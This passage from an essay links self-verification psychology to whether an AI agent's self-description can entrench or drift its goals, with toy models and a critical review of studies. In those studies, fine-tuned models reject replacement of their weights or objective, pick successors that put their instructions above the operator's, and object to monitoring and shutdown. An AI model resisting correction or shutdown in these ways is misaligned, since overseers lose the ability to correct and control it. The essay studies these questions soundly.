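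Therapists may get further by first agreeing with some of what patients think is wrong with them. Swann cites a 1992 study in which Finn and Tonsager established warm relationships with clients and then gave them feedback that fit their self-views, some of it as harsh as telling them they were depressed, angry or obsessional. Two weeks later, these clients had higher self-esteem and were functioning better than a comparison group that had received no feedback. Swann interprets this as the clients feeling that they understood themselves, and that someone could know their faults and still like them. Confirming their specific weaknesses may have helped to change their overall opinion of themselves. But no group received equally careful feedback that contradicted their self-views, so the study cannot show that confirmation caused the improvement.

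### Pushing people further in their own direction

Another method lets therapists make use of resistance. Swann, Pelham and Chidester (1988) asked people leading questions about the roles of men and women, each assuming a more extreme version of the person's own opinion. They asked conservative participants, for example, "Why do you think men always make better bosses than women?"

Suppose a man places himself at 7 on a scale where 9 is the most conservative. He is then asked a question that assumes he is close to 9. If he is sure of his opinion, he will object that he doesn't believe that, and may mention a woman who was the best boss he ever had. After hearing himself argue the more liberal side, he may conclude that he is closer to a 6.

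Participants who were certain of their beliefs resisted the questions, and their beliefs moved considerably in the opposite direction. Uncertain participants offered little resistance and moved toward the extreme position in the question. Anyone using the method has to know how sure the other person is, because with an unsure person it will strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken.

The man might also have lowered his rating only because the question reminded him how extreme a 9 is. That would mean he had changed how he read the scale, not his opinion. Swann reports that a second study ruled this out and found that people's opinions had changed.

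Therapists have used similar methods with traits. A therapist might describe an unassertive patient as a complete doormat, hoping that the patient will protest and become a little more assertive by doing so. Reactance is the tendency to push back when someone threatens one's freedom to choose. In older experiments on reactance, researchers heavy-handedly pressed people to endorse an opinion they already held, and people backed away from it. Swann explains this as self-verification too, with people defending their view of themselves as independent.

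The explanation for the paradoxical method is close to one of the explanations for Swann and Hill's result. In both, people resist a description they think is wrong, then take their own resistance as evidence about themselves. Whether this preserves or changes the self-view depends on which side of the person's real position the description falls. Swann cautions that the paradoxical method produces short-term change, which will not last if the person's friends and family continue to support the old view. The 1988 experiments dealt with beliefs about society, which are closer to values and goals than traits such as dominance are.

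### Are self-views malleable?

In the 1970s, Kenneth Gergen, and separately James Tedeschi and Svenn Lindskold, argued that self-views shift rapidly with people's social surroundings, much more easily than Swann thought. They agreed with Swann about where self-views come from, but disagreed about how much weight people give to their past. If people give it little weight, a new situation can quickly produce a new self-view.

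Many experiments suggest that self-views can change. Kaufman cites work by Ziva Kunda and Rasyid Sanitioso (1989), in which people who learned that extraversion leads to success came to see themselves as more extraverted, while people who learned the same about introversion shifted toward introversion. In a 1981 study by Edward Jones and colleagues, researchers induced people to make a good or bad impression on others, and their self-esteem later rose or fell to match. Dianne Tice reported in 1992 that people who acted out a trait in front of others changed their self-views more than people who did so anonymously.

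Swann replied that such experiments place people in "interpersonal straitjackets". The researchers contradict participants' self-views and then prevent them from resisting as they would in everyday life, such as by arguing, showing what they are really like or going home to someone who knows them. He added that months of intensive therapy often fail to change clients' self-views, and that long-term studies had found self-views and related characteristics to be stable over periods of up to 35 years.

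People's temperaments may change little over the decades, so accurate self-views could be this stable without any resistance to correction. Swann's better evidence is the 1982 experiment, which varied only whether people had a chance to respond, and this determined whether their self-views changed.

Swann explains the changes in self-views that occur in laboratories by distinguishing self-conceptions, which are general and lasting, from self-images, which are specific to a moment. A self-conception is something like a composite of a person's self-images. An evening of failed jokes can make a man feel dull without changing his general belief that he is funny. The distinction is plausible, but it can protect the theory from contrary evidence if researchers decide only afterwards that a change was merely in the self-image. A test would require them to say in advance how long a change must last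 to count as a change in self-conception.

Self-views also change when people are free to resist. McNulty and Swann found that roommates' initial opinions predicted changes in students' self-views, even though the students had months to dispute those opinions. More recently, Brotzeller and Gollwitzer ran four studies with 1,438 people and found that self-views changed more when feedback differed more from them, as the learning rule described earlier predicts. Self-views also changed more when the feedback was worse than the self-view than when it was better. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply reject whatever contradicts them, although people reading feedback in a study have few ways to contest it.

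People may also fail to resist because they do not notice the contradiction. Researchers first showed this in 2005 by asking participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then presenting the other face as their choice. Participants often failed to notice. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) used the same method with political opinions, giving people false feedback about what they had said. According to PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018), participants accepted about half of the false feedback as their own opinion, and the feedback strongly influenced the opinions they gave later. The influence was stronger when the researchers asked them to explain why they held the view.

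These were opinions on prominent political issues, and the participants were often interested in politics. The altered answers seem to have worked because they looked like the participants' own. If a stranger tells someone she is wrong about taxes, she can argue. When she reads what appears to be her own answer, there is nobody to argue with, so she looks for and finds reasons she might have given it.

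Thinking about feedback may help people keep a self-view or lead them to change it. The 1990 experiments on hurried choices suggested that self-verification takes thought. Yet according to the subtitle of *I Think, Therefore I Change* (2025), reflection leads people to change their self-concept after feedback that contradicts it. Both can be true if the effect depends on what people think about. They may reject a remark when they compare it with their existing self-view, but accept it when they look for ways it could be true.

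### The conditions for resistance

Swann's experiments suggest that people resist correction when they are certain of the self-view, when they can answer back, and when they are with people who agree with them. The evidence is most direct for the chance to answer back, because researchers decided who got it, but Kaufman's students had that chance and still moved toward the feedback. The effect of certainty is harder to interpret, since people who are more certain may also have better evidence for their self-view.

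Outside the laboratory, these conditions tend to occur together. Swann reports that people who are sure of their self-views are more likely to have partners who see them the same way. He also thinks that people seldom need to defend a self-view, because they spend most of their time with others who have already accepted it. A self-view can then stay the same for years without anyone testing how firmly the person holds it. The experiments mostly studied the conditions one at a time, and do not show whether being around people who agree with a self-view could preserve it even if the person was never sure of it.

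## How a self-description could hold a goal in place

Most of Swann's evidence concerns traits, but the worry about AI agents is mainly about goals. The two differ in what should change when a description does not match the facts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. A belief about a trait is like the detective's list, which he should correct if it does not match what is in the basket. A goal is like the shopper's list, and if the basket does not match it, the shopper should change what is in the basket.

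Suppose the self-description of the charity's agent includes the line "I put small organizations first", but the agent has spent a week recommending grants to large ones. It could go back to favoring small organizations, which would preserve the goal, or it could rewrite the line to match its recent recommendations, which would change the goal. A self-description of a trait is harder to make true again, because a woman who thinks she is likable cannot make others like her just by deciding to.

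Swann suggests that when people choose a career, a spouse or a home, they ask who they are and what that implies about who they will become. If so, self-views help determine which goals people adopt. But goals can also influence self-views, as when someone goes to therapy to change a self-view that is keeping her from a goal.

### When a self-view works against a goal

In *Avoidance of Continued Success* (1972), Maracek and Mettee tested whether a self-view can affect how well people do at a task. They recruited people with low self-esteem, only some of whom were sure of their low opinion of themselves. They told all of them that they had succeeded, then observed how they performed next. According to Swann, those who were unsure tried to do well, while those who were sure deliberately did badly. He infers that success threatened their view of themselves.

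People usually want to do well at a task, so a self-view seems to have overridden a goal here. But we can't tell from a poor result alone why someone did poorly. Kaufman describes research from 1987 in which people with low self-esteem were more likely to fail on purpose at the start of a task, to lower what others expected of them. A student who usually gets Bs might let himself get a C on the first quiz because his teacher now expects an A+. He may still want good grades and only fear a standard he can't meet.

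In *Self to Self*, the philosopher Velleman (2020) treats the result as a replication of a 1962 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith. Aronson and Carlsmith asked participants to pick out photographs of people with schizophrenia from a set that actually came from a Harvard yearbook. There were no right answers, so the researchers could invent the scores. The scores showed some participants failing repeatedly and then starting to succeed. When these participants had a chance to redo the last set, they changed more of their answers than those whose scores had been consistent, as if they were trying to go back to failing.

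Other researchers have only occasionally replicated this result. According to Swann, this is because most of them tested self-views that participants had formed minutes earlier about an unfamiliar task, and so did not hold firmly. Velleman considers Maracek and Mettee's experiment the most persuasive replication because their participants held long-standing opinions of themselves. Even so, he concludes that this research does not clearly show a wish for consistency.

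The experiment also did not test whether a self-view keeps a goal in place. At most, it shows that a self-view can interfere with a goal a person already has. Similarly, an agent whose self-description includes both "I finish what I start" and "I am bad at long projects" might give up on long projects even if no one changed the first statement.

### Goals that define a person

Some goals are also self-views. Someone who wants to be a musician may already think of herself as one, and look for signs that she is right, such as a degree, a job or other people's recognition. Gollwitzer and Wicklund (1985) call these self-defining goals in *Self-Symbolizing and the Neglect of Others' Perspectives*. In their theory, a person who lacks one sign of having reached such a goal looks for another to make up for it. They had found in 1981 that among people committed to a field, those with less education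 in it wanted to teach more people than those with more education did.

For the first experiment in their 1985 article, they chose female students who cared a lot about having a career and less about having a family. The women came to the laboratory in pairs and filled in a personality questionnaire. The experimenter then showed each of them the supposedly ideal answers for a professional woman. In every pair, he made the ideal close to one woman's answers and far from the other's.

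A second experimenter, apparently running an unrelated study, asked both women to call out their own strengths for a professional career. She had seven spaces to fill and wrote down the first strength she heard in each round, so a woman who answered quickly kept her partner from contributing. The woman who had received the discouraging feedback filled more spaces than her partner in 11 of 15 pairs, fewer in 2 and the same number in 2. When the topic was strengths as a mother, women who had received discouraging feedback filled more spaces in only 4 of 15 pairs. General frustration would not explain why the results differed by topic.

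In a second experiment, men committed to activities such as journalism or mathematics described their abilities to an attractive woman they expected to meet. When she seemed to prefer modest men, participants who had received discouraging feedback described themselves less modestly than those who had received encouraging feedback.

These results suggest a difference between goals and traits. Gollwitzer and Wicklund contrast self-defining goals with self-schemas, Hazel Markus's 1977 term for well-established views of what one is already like. People with a self-defining goal respond to bad news by trying harder, whereas in Markus's account people with a self-schema resist evidence against it and stay as they are. Discouraging feedback can leave a goal intact even if the person fully believes it, because failing to become a musician is not evidence that someone doesn't want to be one.

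However, the experiments lasted about an hour at most and measured how people described themselves, not how hard they worked toward a career. In the first experiment, the average difference was modest (3.9 strengths against 3.1). Women who had received discouraging feedback also rated having the ideal personality as less important than the other women did (3.1 against 5.6 on a nine-point scale), so they may have partly dismissed the feedback. They were told that they were unsuited to their goal, but nobody asked them to replace it. The theory does not predict extra effort from people who have given up a goal, but the experiments do not show what leads people to give one up.

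### Acting so as to make sense to oneself

Velleman offers a more general reason why a self-description might affect goals. In "From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy", a 2000 essay reprinted in *Self to Self*, he starts with an example from Prescott Lecky. Lecky thought that some intelligent students never learn to spell, despite years of tutoring, because they have come to define themselves as poor spellers. He argued that such a student misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal, since spelling well and stealing would both be out of character.

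Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated but was right that people want to understand what they are doing. They can satisfy this wish by looking for an explanation after they act, or by choosing beforehand to do something they will be able to explain. If a man thinks he is angry, retaliating makes sense to him, so he comes to think that he will retaliate, and then does so partly because this makes his behavior match his thought. On Velleman's view, that thought is an intention, a description of one's own future behavior that one then makes true.

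He applies the idea to a machine in another essay in the book, "The Self as Narrator". Daniel Dennett had imagined a robot that tells stories about a character called Gilbert, whose adventures resemble what happens to the robot. If someone locks the robot in a closet, it tells a story in which Gilbert is locked in a closet. Velleman points out that a robot able to fit its story to its life could also act to fit the story. It could announce that it was going into the closet and then go in because it had said so. An agent that reads a self-description before it acts is in a similar position, although the thought experiment does not show that actual agents tend to make their behavior match the description.

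There is some evidence that people act in line with what they believe about themselves. Velleman cites a 1987 study in which people who predicted that they would vote went on to vote at a higher rate than average. In a 1975 study by Miller, Brickman and Bolen, teaching children that they were tidy reduced littering more, and for longer, than teaching them that they ought to be tidy. But being called tidy is flattering, so the children may have been trying to live up to a compliment.

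Daniel Wegner, Robin Vallacher and colleagues published an experiment in 1986 that bears more directly on goals. Participants did a clerical task, then filled in a questionnaire that suggested either unselfish descriptions of what they had been doing, such as helping the experimenter, or selfish ones, such as earning extra credit. Participants who had thought of the task in mechanical terms, such as making marks on paper, were more likely to accept the suggestion. They were then more interested in future studies advertised in the same terms. The description of what they had just done influenced what they wanted to do next, as an agent's note about one session might influence its aims in the next. The selfish descriptions had the same effect as the unselfish ones, so a wish to look good does not easily explain the result.

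Velleman acknowledges that his reasons for hoping Lecky was right are philosophical, not empirical. He also notes that Swann's research does not show that people with negative self-views generally act in ways that make those views true.

Even if people want to make sense to themselves, their goals may still change. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith (1959), people did a very boring task and then agreed to tell someone else that it was fun. Those paid $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. Velleman's explanation is that $1 seemed too little to explain the lie, and because the people paid $1 could no longer change what they had said, they changed their view of what they had thought of the task.

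The same wish could therefore have opposite effects on a goal before and after a decision. Before the charity's agent makes a decision, the line about small organizations gives it a reason to choose a small one. If it has already chosen several large ones, perhaps because of an unusual batch of applications, it can make sense of its behavior by changing the line, or by finding an explanation that lets it keep the line, such as that the large organizations run small local projects. Velleman discusses a similar case from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin, in which a son wants to lie to his parents so that he can go on vacation with his friends. The son is willing to lie only if he can fit the lie into his picture of himself. A person who is good at finding such explanations could keep the same self-description while behaving quite differently.

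### An identity that other people confirm

Swann's group has also studied endorsement of violence, which is closer to a goal than likability is. *Behind the Blackpill* (Rousis, Martel, Bosson and Swann, 2023) is about incels, or "involuntary celibates", men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual or romantic partners. Rousis and colleagues found that self-verification and identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group, predicted how much self-identified incels endorsed violence against women.

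One possible explanation is that a man who thinks he is unlovable feels understood among people who agree, becomes attached to them and adopts their hostility. *Feeling Understood Fosters Identity Fusion* (2024), by Gómez, Vázquez and Swann, supports the step from feeling understood to becoming attached.

But a man who already approves of violence may feel especially well understood in a group that shares his views, which would produce the same association. Endorsing violence also differs from intending to commit it. Even if having his identity confirmed did lead a man to endorse violence, this would explain how he acquired an aim without showing that the aim became harder to change the longer he held it.

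### How much error a false description needs

A simple model can show what would make a goal more resistant to change over time, although the research on people does not measure this growth. The economic model in *Fragile Self Esteem* has a similar loop for beliefs about one's own ability, in which high self-esteem is sustained by recalling more successes and low self-esteem by recalling more failures. According to an earlier draft, *Fragile Self-Esteem*, several levels of self-esteem can each sustain themselves this way, but a shock that makes someone search their memory afresh can move them abruptly from one level to another, even if their self-view had been stable.

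An agent has a similar loop if it acts on its self-description and later uses its notes to decide whether to keep that description. Suppose it keeps the description as long as more notes support it than contradict it. Suppose also that the description is false, so that more than half of events, a share *t*, contradict it. If the agent records every event accurately, contradicting notes will eventually outnumber supporting ones, and the agent will drop the description.

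Now suppose that the agent misreads a share *q* of the contradicting events as support. The supporting notes then make up 1 − *t* + *qt* of all events, and the contradicting notes make up *t* − *qt*. The description survives if

1 − *t* + *qt* > *t* − *qt*, which means *q* > (2*t* − 1) / (2*t*).

If the agent instead forgets a share *d* of the contradicting events, and misreads none, it has supporting notes for 1 − *t* of events and contradicting notes for *t* − *dt*. The description survives if

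1 − *t* > *t* − *dt*, which means *d* > (2*t* − 1) / *t*.

The second threshold is twice the first because forgetting a contradiction only removes a note from one side, while misreading it also adds a note to the other. With *t* = 0.6, 60 of every 100 events contradict the description and 40 support it. If the agent misreads 10 of the 60 contradictions, or one sixth, the two sides are equal at 50 each. If it forgets contradictions instead, it must forget 20, or one third, to make the sides equal at 40 each. Above either threshold, the false description sustains itself.

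| Events that contradict the description | Share misread must exceed | Share forgotten must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 75% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 44% | 89% |

An agent that makes both kinds of error needs fewer of each. The combined condition is 2*q* + *d* > (2*t* − 1) / *t*. When *t* = 0.6, misreading 10 percent of the contradictions and forgetting another 15 percent just satisfies this condition.

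A mildly false description therefore takes little error to sustain, but one that nearly every event contradicts takes a great deal. The kind of error also matters when applying the model to people. Someone who dismisses a compliment as mere politeness has discarded it, which affects the count in the same way as forgetting it. She misreads it in the model's sense only if she takes it as further proof of her faults, for example by deciding that the speaker was being sarcastic. Most of the selective disbelief in Swann's research seems to be discarding, so it would have to meet the higher threshold. The experiments on human recall do not establish how much people forget.

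### A description that makes itself true

With goals, a self-description may influence the decisions that determine whether it is accurate, a possibility the model has left out so far. Whether an agent puts small organizations first depends on its own decisions, while being liked depends partly on other people.

Suppose that without the line about small organizations, the charity's agent would favor the larger applicant in 60 percent of decisions. Reading the line changes a share *a* of those decisions in favor of the smaller applicant. Each change replaces a contradiction with support, so the arithmetic is the same as for misreading, and the description survives if *a* exceeds (2*t* − 1) / (2*t*). Here *t* is 0.6, so most of the agent's notes will support the line if it changes more than one sixth of those decisions.

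In this case the agent doesn't misread or forget anything, and its notes accurately record that it usually favors small organizations. But the notes are poor evidence of what the agent would do without the line, because the line helped produce the behavior they record. To find that out, someone would have to remove both the line and the notes and see what the agent does.

### Certainty that grows with the record

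The misreading threshold also appears in *First Impressions Matter* (1999), by the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag. In their model, a person starts with no preference between two hypotheses and tries to work out which is true from a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong. Once one hypothesis seems more likely, the person unknowingly misreads some of the signals against it as support, but otherwise updates by Bayes' rule. If the share misread is above the threshold, the person may become almost certain of the false hypothesis and remain so however many more signals arrive.

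Suppose that 60 percent of signals are right and that a person misreads a quarter of the signals against their favored hypothesis as support for it. If the hypothesis is false, on average 55 of every 100 signals will seem to support it and 45 will seem to contradict it. Each signal multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the direction it points, so a person who starts at even odds and counts 10 more signals for the hypothesis than against it will put the odds at about 58 to 1 in its favor. If they had read the same signals correctly, they would have put the odds at more than 3,000 to 1 against it.

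A person in this situation can still end up right. The true hypothesis is more likely to get ahead first, and once it is ahead, the person misreads signals in its favor too. With these numbers, the chance of settling permanently on the false hypothesis is 17.5 percent. It would be zero if the person misread only a tenth of the contradictions, which is below the threshold of one sixth.

An agent that begins with a written description, however, starts with a preference. If the description is false but ahead by only one note, there is an 82 percent chance that later events will erase that lead at some point. If it is ahead by ten, the chance falls to 13 percent. The lead tends to grow by one note every ten events, so a false description usually becomes harder to dislodge the longer the agent has it. This entrenches the agent's goal even if the agent has no wish to stay the same.

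The result depends on the agent not knowing about its own errors. If the description were true, 60 percent of events would support it and, after misreading, 70 percent of the notes would. An agent that knew this could recognize that 55 percent was too low and conclude that the description was false. The model also treats a correction as one more piece of evidence. If the director's new instruction counts for no more than any other note, a hundred old notes will outweigh it. An agent that follows a genuine instruction from the director, whatever its notes contain, would change its goal immediately.

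### When each version comes from the one before

Research on how languages change has produced the opposite result. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied a chain of learners. The first learner produces some data, such as a set of sentences. The second uses the data to infer the first learner's language, then produces new data for the third, and so on. All the learners start with the same prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible language before seeing any data.

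Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a language in proportion to its probability given the data, the chance of finding a particular language approaches its prior probability as the chain grows, whatever language the chain began with. To see why, suppose the current learner's language is already distributed according to the prior. The data will then be distributed just as the next learner would expect before seeing them, so that learner's choice of language, averaged over all the data that might appear, also follows the prior. Any other distribution moves toward the prior as long as each learner's data leave some uncertainty.

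An agent that repeatedly rewrites its self-description resembles such a chain. The same model, with the same weights, does each rewrite, so its default tendencies act as the shared prior. Suppose it gives, by default, a 20 percent chance to "I put small organizations first" and 80 percent to "I ignore size". After each session it keeps only one brief summary, which indicates the right goal 90 percent of the time. It infers its goal from that summary at the next session.

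In that case, an agent that starts out favoring small organizations has a 63 percent chance of still favoring them after one rewriting. The chance falls to 23 percent after five rewritings and approaches 20 percent with more. The agent weighs each summary correctly by Bayes' rule. It loses the goal because each summary is slightly unreliable and the model's prior probabilities fill the gap.

The outcome depends on how the agent infers its goal. If it always chose the most likely goal, instead of choosing each goal in proportion to its probability, it would eventually spend half its time with each. If the default chance of favoring small organizations were only 5 percent, an agent that chose this way would ignore the summary and switch to its default immediately.

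Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested a similar chain with people, also in 2007. Each participant learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous participant's answers. Most chains ended with a straight line in which both quantities increased together, whatever relationship they started with. People apparently found that relationship the most natural, and it replaced the original even though nobody was trying to change the original.

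In an even simpler case, suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of replacing a particular trait with the model's default each time it rewrites its self-description, and that the original never returns. The chance that the trait survives *n* rewritings is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 60 percent after 10 rewritings, 36 percent after 20 and about 8 percent after 50. For the trait to have a 90 percent chance of surviving 50 rewritings, the chance of replacement would have to be about 0.2 percent per rewriting, or one in 475. The same figures apply to a goal if it is equally easy to replace.

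### Which assumptions lead to which result

Both kinds of model include an agent that reads its own output, so this alone does not determine whether a goal becomes entrenched or drifts. One difference is that errors in Rabin and Schrag's model favor whatever the person already believes, while errors in the rewriting example favor the model's default, regardless of the current description. If the description matches the default, both kinds of error help to preserve it.

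The models also differ in what the agent keeps. Entrenchment requires the agent to keep adding to its record, so that each new contradiction is weighed against everything already there. Drift requires each version of the self-description to replace the last, so that lost details cannot be recovered. Rewriting errors therefore don't accumulate if the agent copies its self-description word for word, and corrections don't become harder to make if it never adds to its record.

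Many agents could have some of both. Suppose again that each rewriting has a 5 percent chance of replacing the original goal with the default, but that the agent also keeps its old notes. Whenever the default is in place, those notes give the agent a chance *r* of restoring the original at the next rewriting. In the long run, the share of agents with the original goal will be *r* / (*r* + 0.05). If *r* is also 5 percent, half the agents will have the original goal, and if *r* is 20 percent, four fifths will.

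But *r* is unlikely to stay the same. While the default is in place, the agent acts on it and writes new notes that support it. The longer this continues, the smaller the share of notes that mention the original goal, and the less likely the agent is to restore it. The agent would then have drifted to a goal that nobody gave it and become entrenched in it.

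## Whether a language model's self-description governs its choices

The line "I put small organizations first" can entrench the charity agent's goal only if it changes some of the agent's decisions. To test whether self-descriptions affect decisions, researchers have supplied them as text and have also built them into models through fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples. The most detailed experiments on goals use fine-tuning, so they test a more permanent kind of self-description than the text in an identity file.

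### Training models to identify with a goal

A model can act on a description that appeared only in its training data. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements about a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the model then answered in German when prompted to respond as Pangolin.

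Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, did something similar with the word "I". For a language model, the word could refer to its weights, one running process (an instance), the family of models it belongs to, its goal or its preferences. Deleting the model's weights would end it if "I" refers to those weights, but if "I" refers to its goal, it would continue as long as another system pursues that goal.

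Hao and Ho produced 1,200 short dialogues for each of these self-conceptions. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to, what else would count as the same individual and when that individual would end. In the goal dialogues, the model is its objective, whatever that is, and a new objective would make it a different individual. Another AI model checked that no dialogue expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment, so the training never suggested that ending would be bad. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned five models with public weights separately on each set, producing 25 versions.

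In the main test, the model was supposedly checking records for an organization. It read a proposal to end one of the five things, for example by replacing its objective, and the operator let it decide. The work gave no reason to refuse. Hao and Ho report that each self-conception increased rejections of the change that would end it, by 45 percentage points for the weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for the preferences. Resistance to the other changes mostly fell.

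They describe these increases as changes from the original models, but their published rates for each model give different figures. The table shows how often, on average, the five models rejected the change that would end each thing.

| Self-conception | Original models | Versions with this self-conception | Versions with the other four | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% | 45 |
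| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% | 52 |
| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% | 27 |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% | 8 |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% | 24 |

The reported increases are close to the difference between each version and the other four. Compared with the original models, rejections rose by about 18 points for weights, 32 for instance and 43 for family, did not change for goals, and fell by 6 for preferences. The original models already rejected nearly every change to their preferences, so that rate could hardly rise.

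This is weak evidence that goals become entrenched. The versions that identified with a running process rejected a new objective more often (85 percent) than the versions that identified with the objective. One model, gpt-oss-120b, distorts the average because its original version gave a decision about the objective in only 9 of 64 responses. Across the other four models, identifying with the goal raised rejections from 64 to 79 percent on average, with large increases in two models and small decreases in two.

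A self-description can also make a goal easier to change. Versions that identified with their model family rejected a new objective only 33 percent of the time, and new preferences 41 percent of the time. Some of this may be a side effect of fine-tuning, since all five self-conceptions lowered the average rate of rejecting new preferences. Hao and Ho could have measured this effect by fine-tuning a version on text unrelated to identity, but they did not.

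In another scenario, the model chose three parts of its setup to carry over to a second deployment and ranked them by priority. Hao and Ho report that identifying with the goal made models rank their objective first 46 percentage points more often. This figure, too, matches the comparison with the other versions. The original models ranked the objective first 59 percent of the time, and the goal versions 77 percent. Three of the five original models ranked it first at least 89 percent of the time without any training to identify with it.

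### Copies and successors

Identifying with a goal made models more willing to be replaced, provided that the goal continued. Hao and Ho asked models to approve shutting down their current deployment and giving its work to another system. When the other system was identical, models that identified with a goal approved 95 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original models. When the other system had a different objective and differed in every other way too, the figures were 52 and 58 percent. An agent that identifies with its goal might accept shutdown easily and still object to a new instruction about what to fund.

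Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure their successor. The original models chose a successor that saw itself as a separate individual and took instructions from the operator 96 percent of the time. The goal versions did so 46 percent of the time. In another 44 percent of cases, they chose a successor that saw itself as their continuation, and in 10 percent, one that put their instructions above the operator's. Hao and Ho describe choosing a continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario contained no instruction about which option to choose and did not specify whose orders a continuation would follow.

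In a further test, the successor's training data contained equal shares of examples teaching six self-conceptions, and the models could leave the shares equal or increase one to half of the total. The fine-tuned versions increased the share teaching their own self-conception in 67 to 88 percent of responses, depending on the self-conception. For the goals self-conception, the figure was 77 percent, compared with 36 percent among the original models.

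If a self-conception spreads to successors in this way, it could outlast the model that first had it. But the models may have chosen those examples because fine-tuning had taught them that the examples were correct, an explanation that resembles Gregg's credibility account. The versions that identified with a running process also favored their own group (69 percent), even though no successor could be the same process.

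Hao and Ho tried to separate these explanations by letting models decide whether the successor would keep what they identified with. The goal versions gave it their own objective 98 percent of the time, but the original models kept their preferences just as often. When three of the goal versions configured the successor of an unrelated system, they kept that system's objective in 83 to 100 percent of responses. This looks more like a general tendency to carry over existing settings than an attempt at self-preservation.

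All these results come from a single training seed (one setting of the random choices made during training) and from forced choices about imaginary situations. No model acted on its choice. The operator had invited the model to decide, so a rejection was not disobedience. The experiments therefore do not show what these models would do if the operator gave them a new objective without asking. The self-conception was in the weights, unlike one stored in an identity file, which someone can replace between sessions.

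### Other effects of training on self-descriptions

*The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to claim that they are conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that those models then expressed preferences that did not appear in the training text. They objected to having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about being shut down, and said they wanted persistent memory and autonomy. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models.

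The models nevertheless remained "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks. An agent can express a wish to keep its memory and still do as it is told. People often write about conscious beings as fearing death and wanting privacy, so a model trained to claim consciousness may also make the other claims that usually go with it. That would explain the new preferences even if the models' existing goals had not grown stronger.

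Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for answering questions about themselves in a human-like way, for example as if they wanted to go on existing, and compared them with models rewarded for the opposite. The human-like models were less easily led into agreeing with the user by questions designed to test this, but they were also less truthful on a standard test. This is weak evidence that models whose answers express a stronger sense of self yield less to other people. Because the two groups were trained in opposite directions, the comparison does not show whether the differences came from the human-like training, the opposite training or both.

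Descriptions of AI in general can also affect behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behavior. The effects shrank after later training but did not disappear. A model's default tendencies may therefore depend partly on the descriptions of AI in its pretraining text, even before anyone writes it an identity file.

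### How little models know about their own behavior

If a model's self-description governed its behavior, one might expect the model to predict that behavior well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used nine sets of tests for behaviors including lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to users.

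In one test, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, for each of many exam subjects. They also asked the model to estimate these rates, and calculated how closely its estimates ranked the subjects in the same order as the measured rates. They then asked the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared the results.

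| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the same description | .16 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | .35 |
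| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers also predicted other models' behavior almost as well as its own. The models differed considerably on some of the tests, such as following a company's policies while using tools, so similarity between models does not explain this result. The most capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior.

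Naming the model in the question did make its answers more flattering. For behaviors that are harmful at high rates, it gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general. In a person, this would look like self-enhancement rather than self-verification. In a model, a likely reason is that developers train it to describe and display acceptable behavior, and this training changes its descriptions more than its behavior.

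Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at predicting the kind of behavior in those records, but the fine-tuning changed that behavior too, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

These tests compare situations within one model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models with one another. Earlier researchers had given models personality questionnaires designed for people, so a mismatch between the models' answers and their behavior might only have meant that human traits don't describe models well. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

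The models described themselves very consistently, but their self-descriptions had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of their behavior. For caution, the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people judged it slightly more guarded. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at .40, but with 25 models even that could be due to chance. A model's consistent description of itself is therefore not evidence that it consistently acts that way.

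Contreras also had other language models rate the behavior. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness to the user agreed much better with those ratings (.53) than with people's ratings (.18), though the difference barely reached statistical significance. If it holds up, a second model asked to check an agent's account of itself could confirm an account that people would reject.

### Descriptions that a model reads

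A model that cannot describe itself accurately might still follow a description that someone gives it. Many studies have tested this with personas, short texts in the prompt that describe the model as a particular kind of character. The results seem to conflict.

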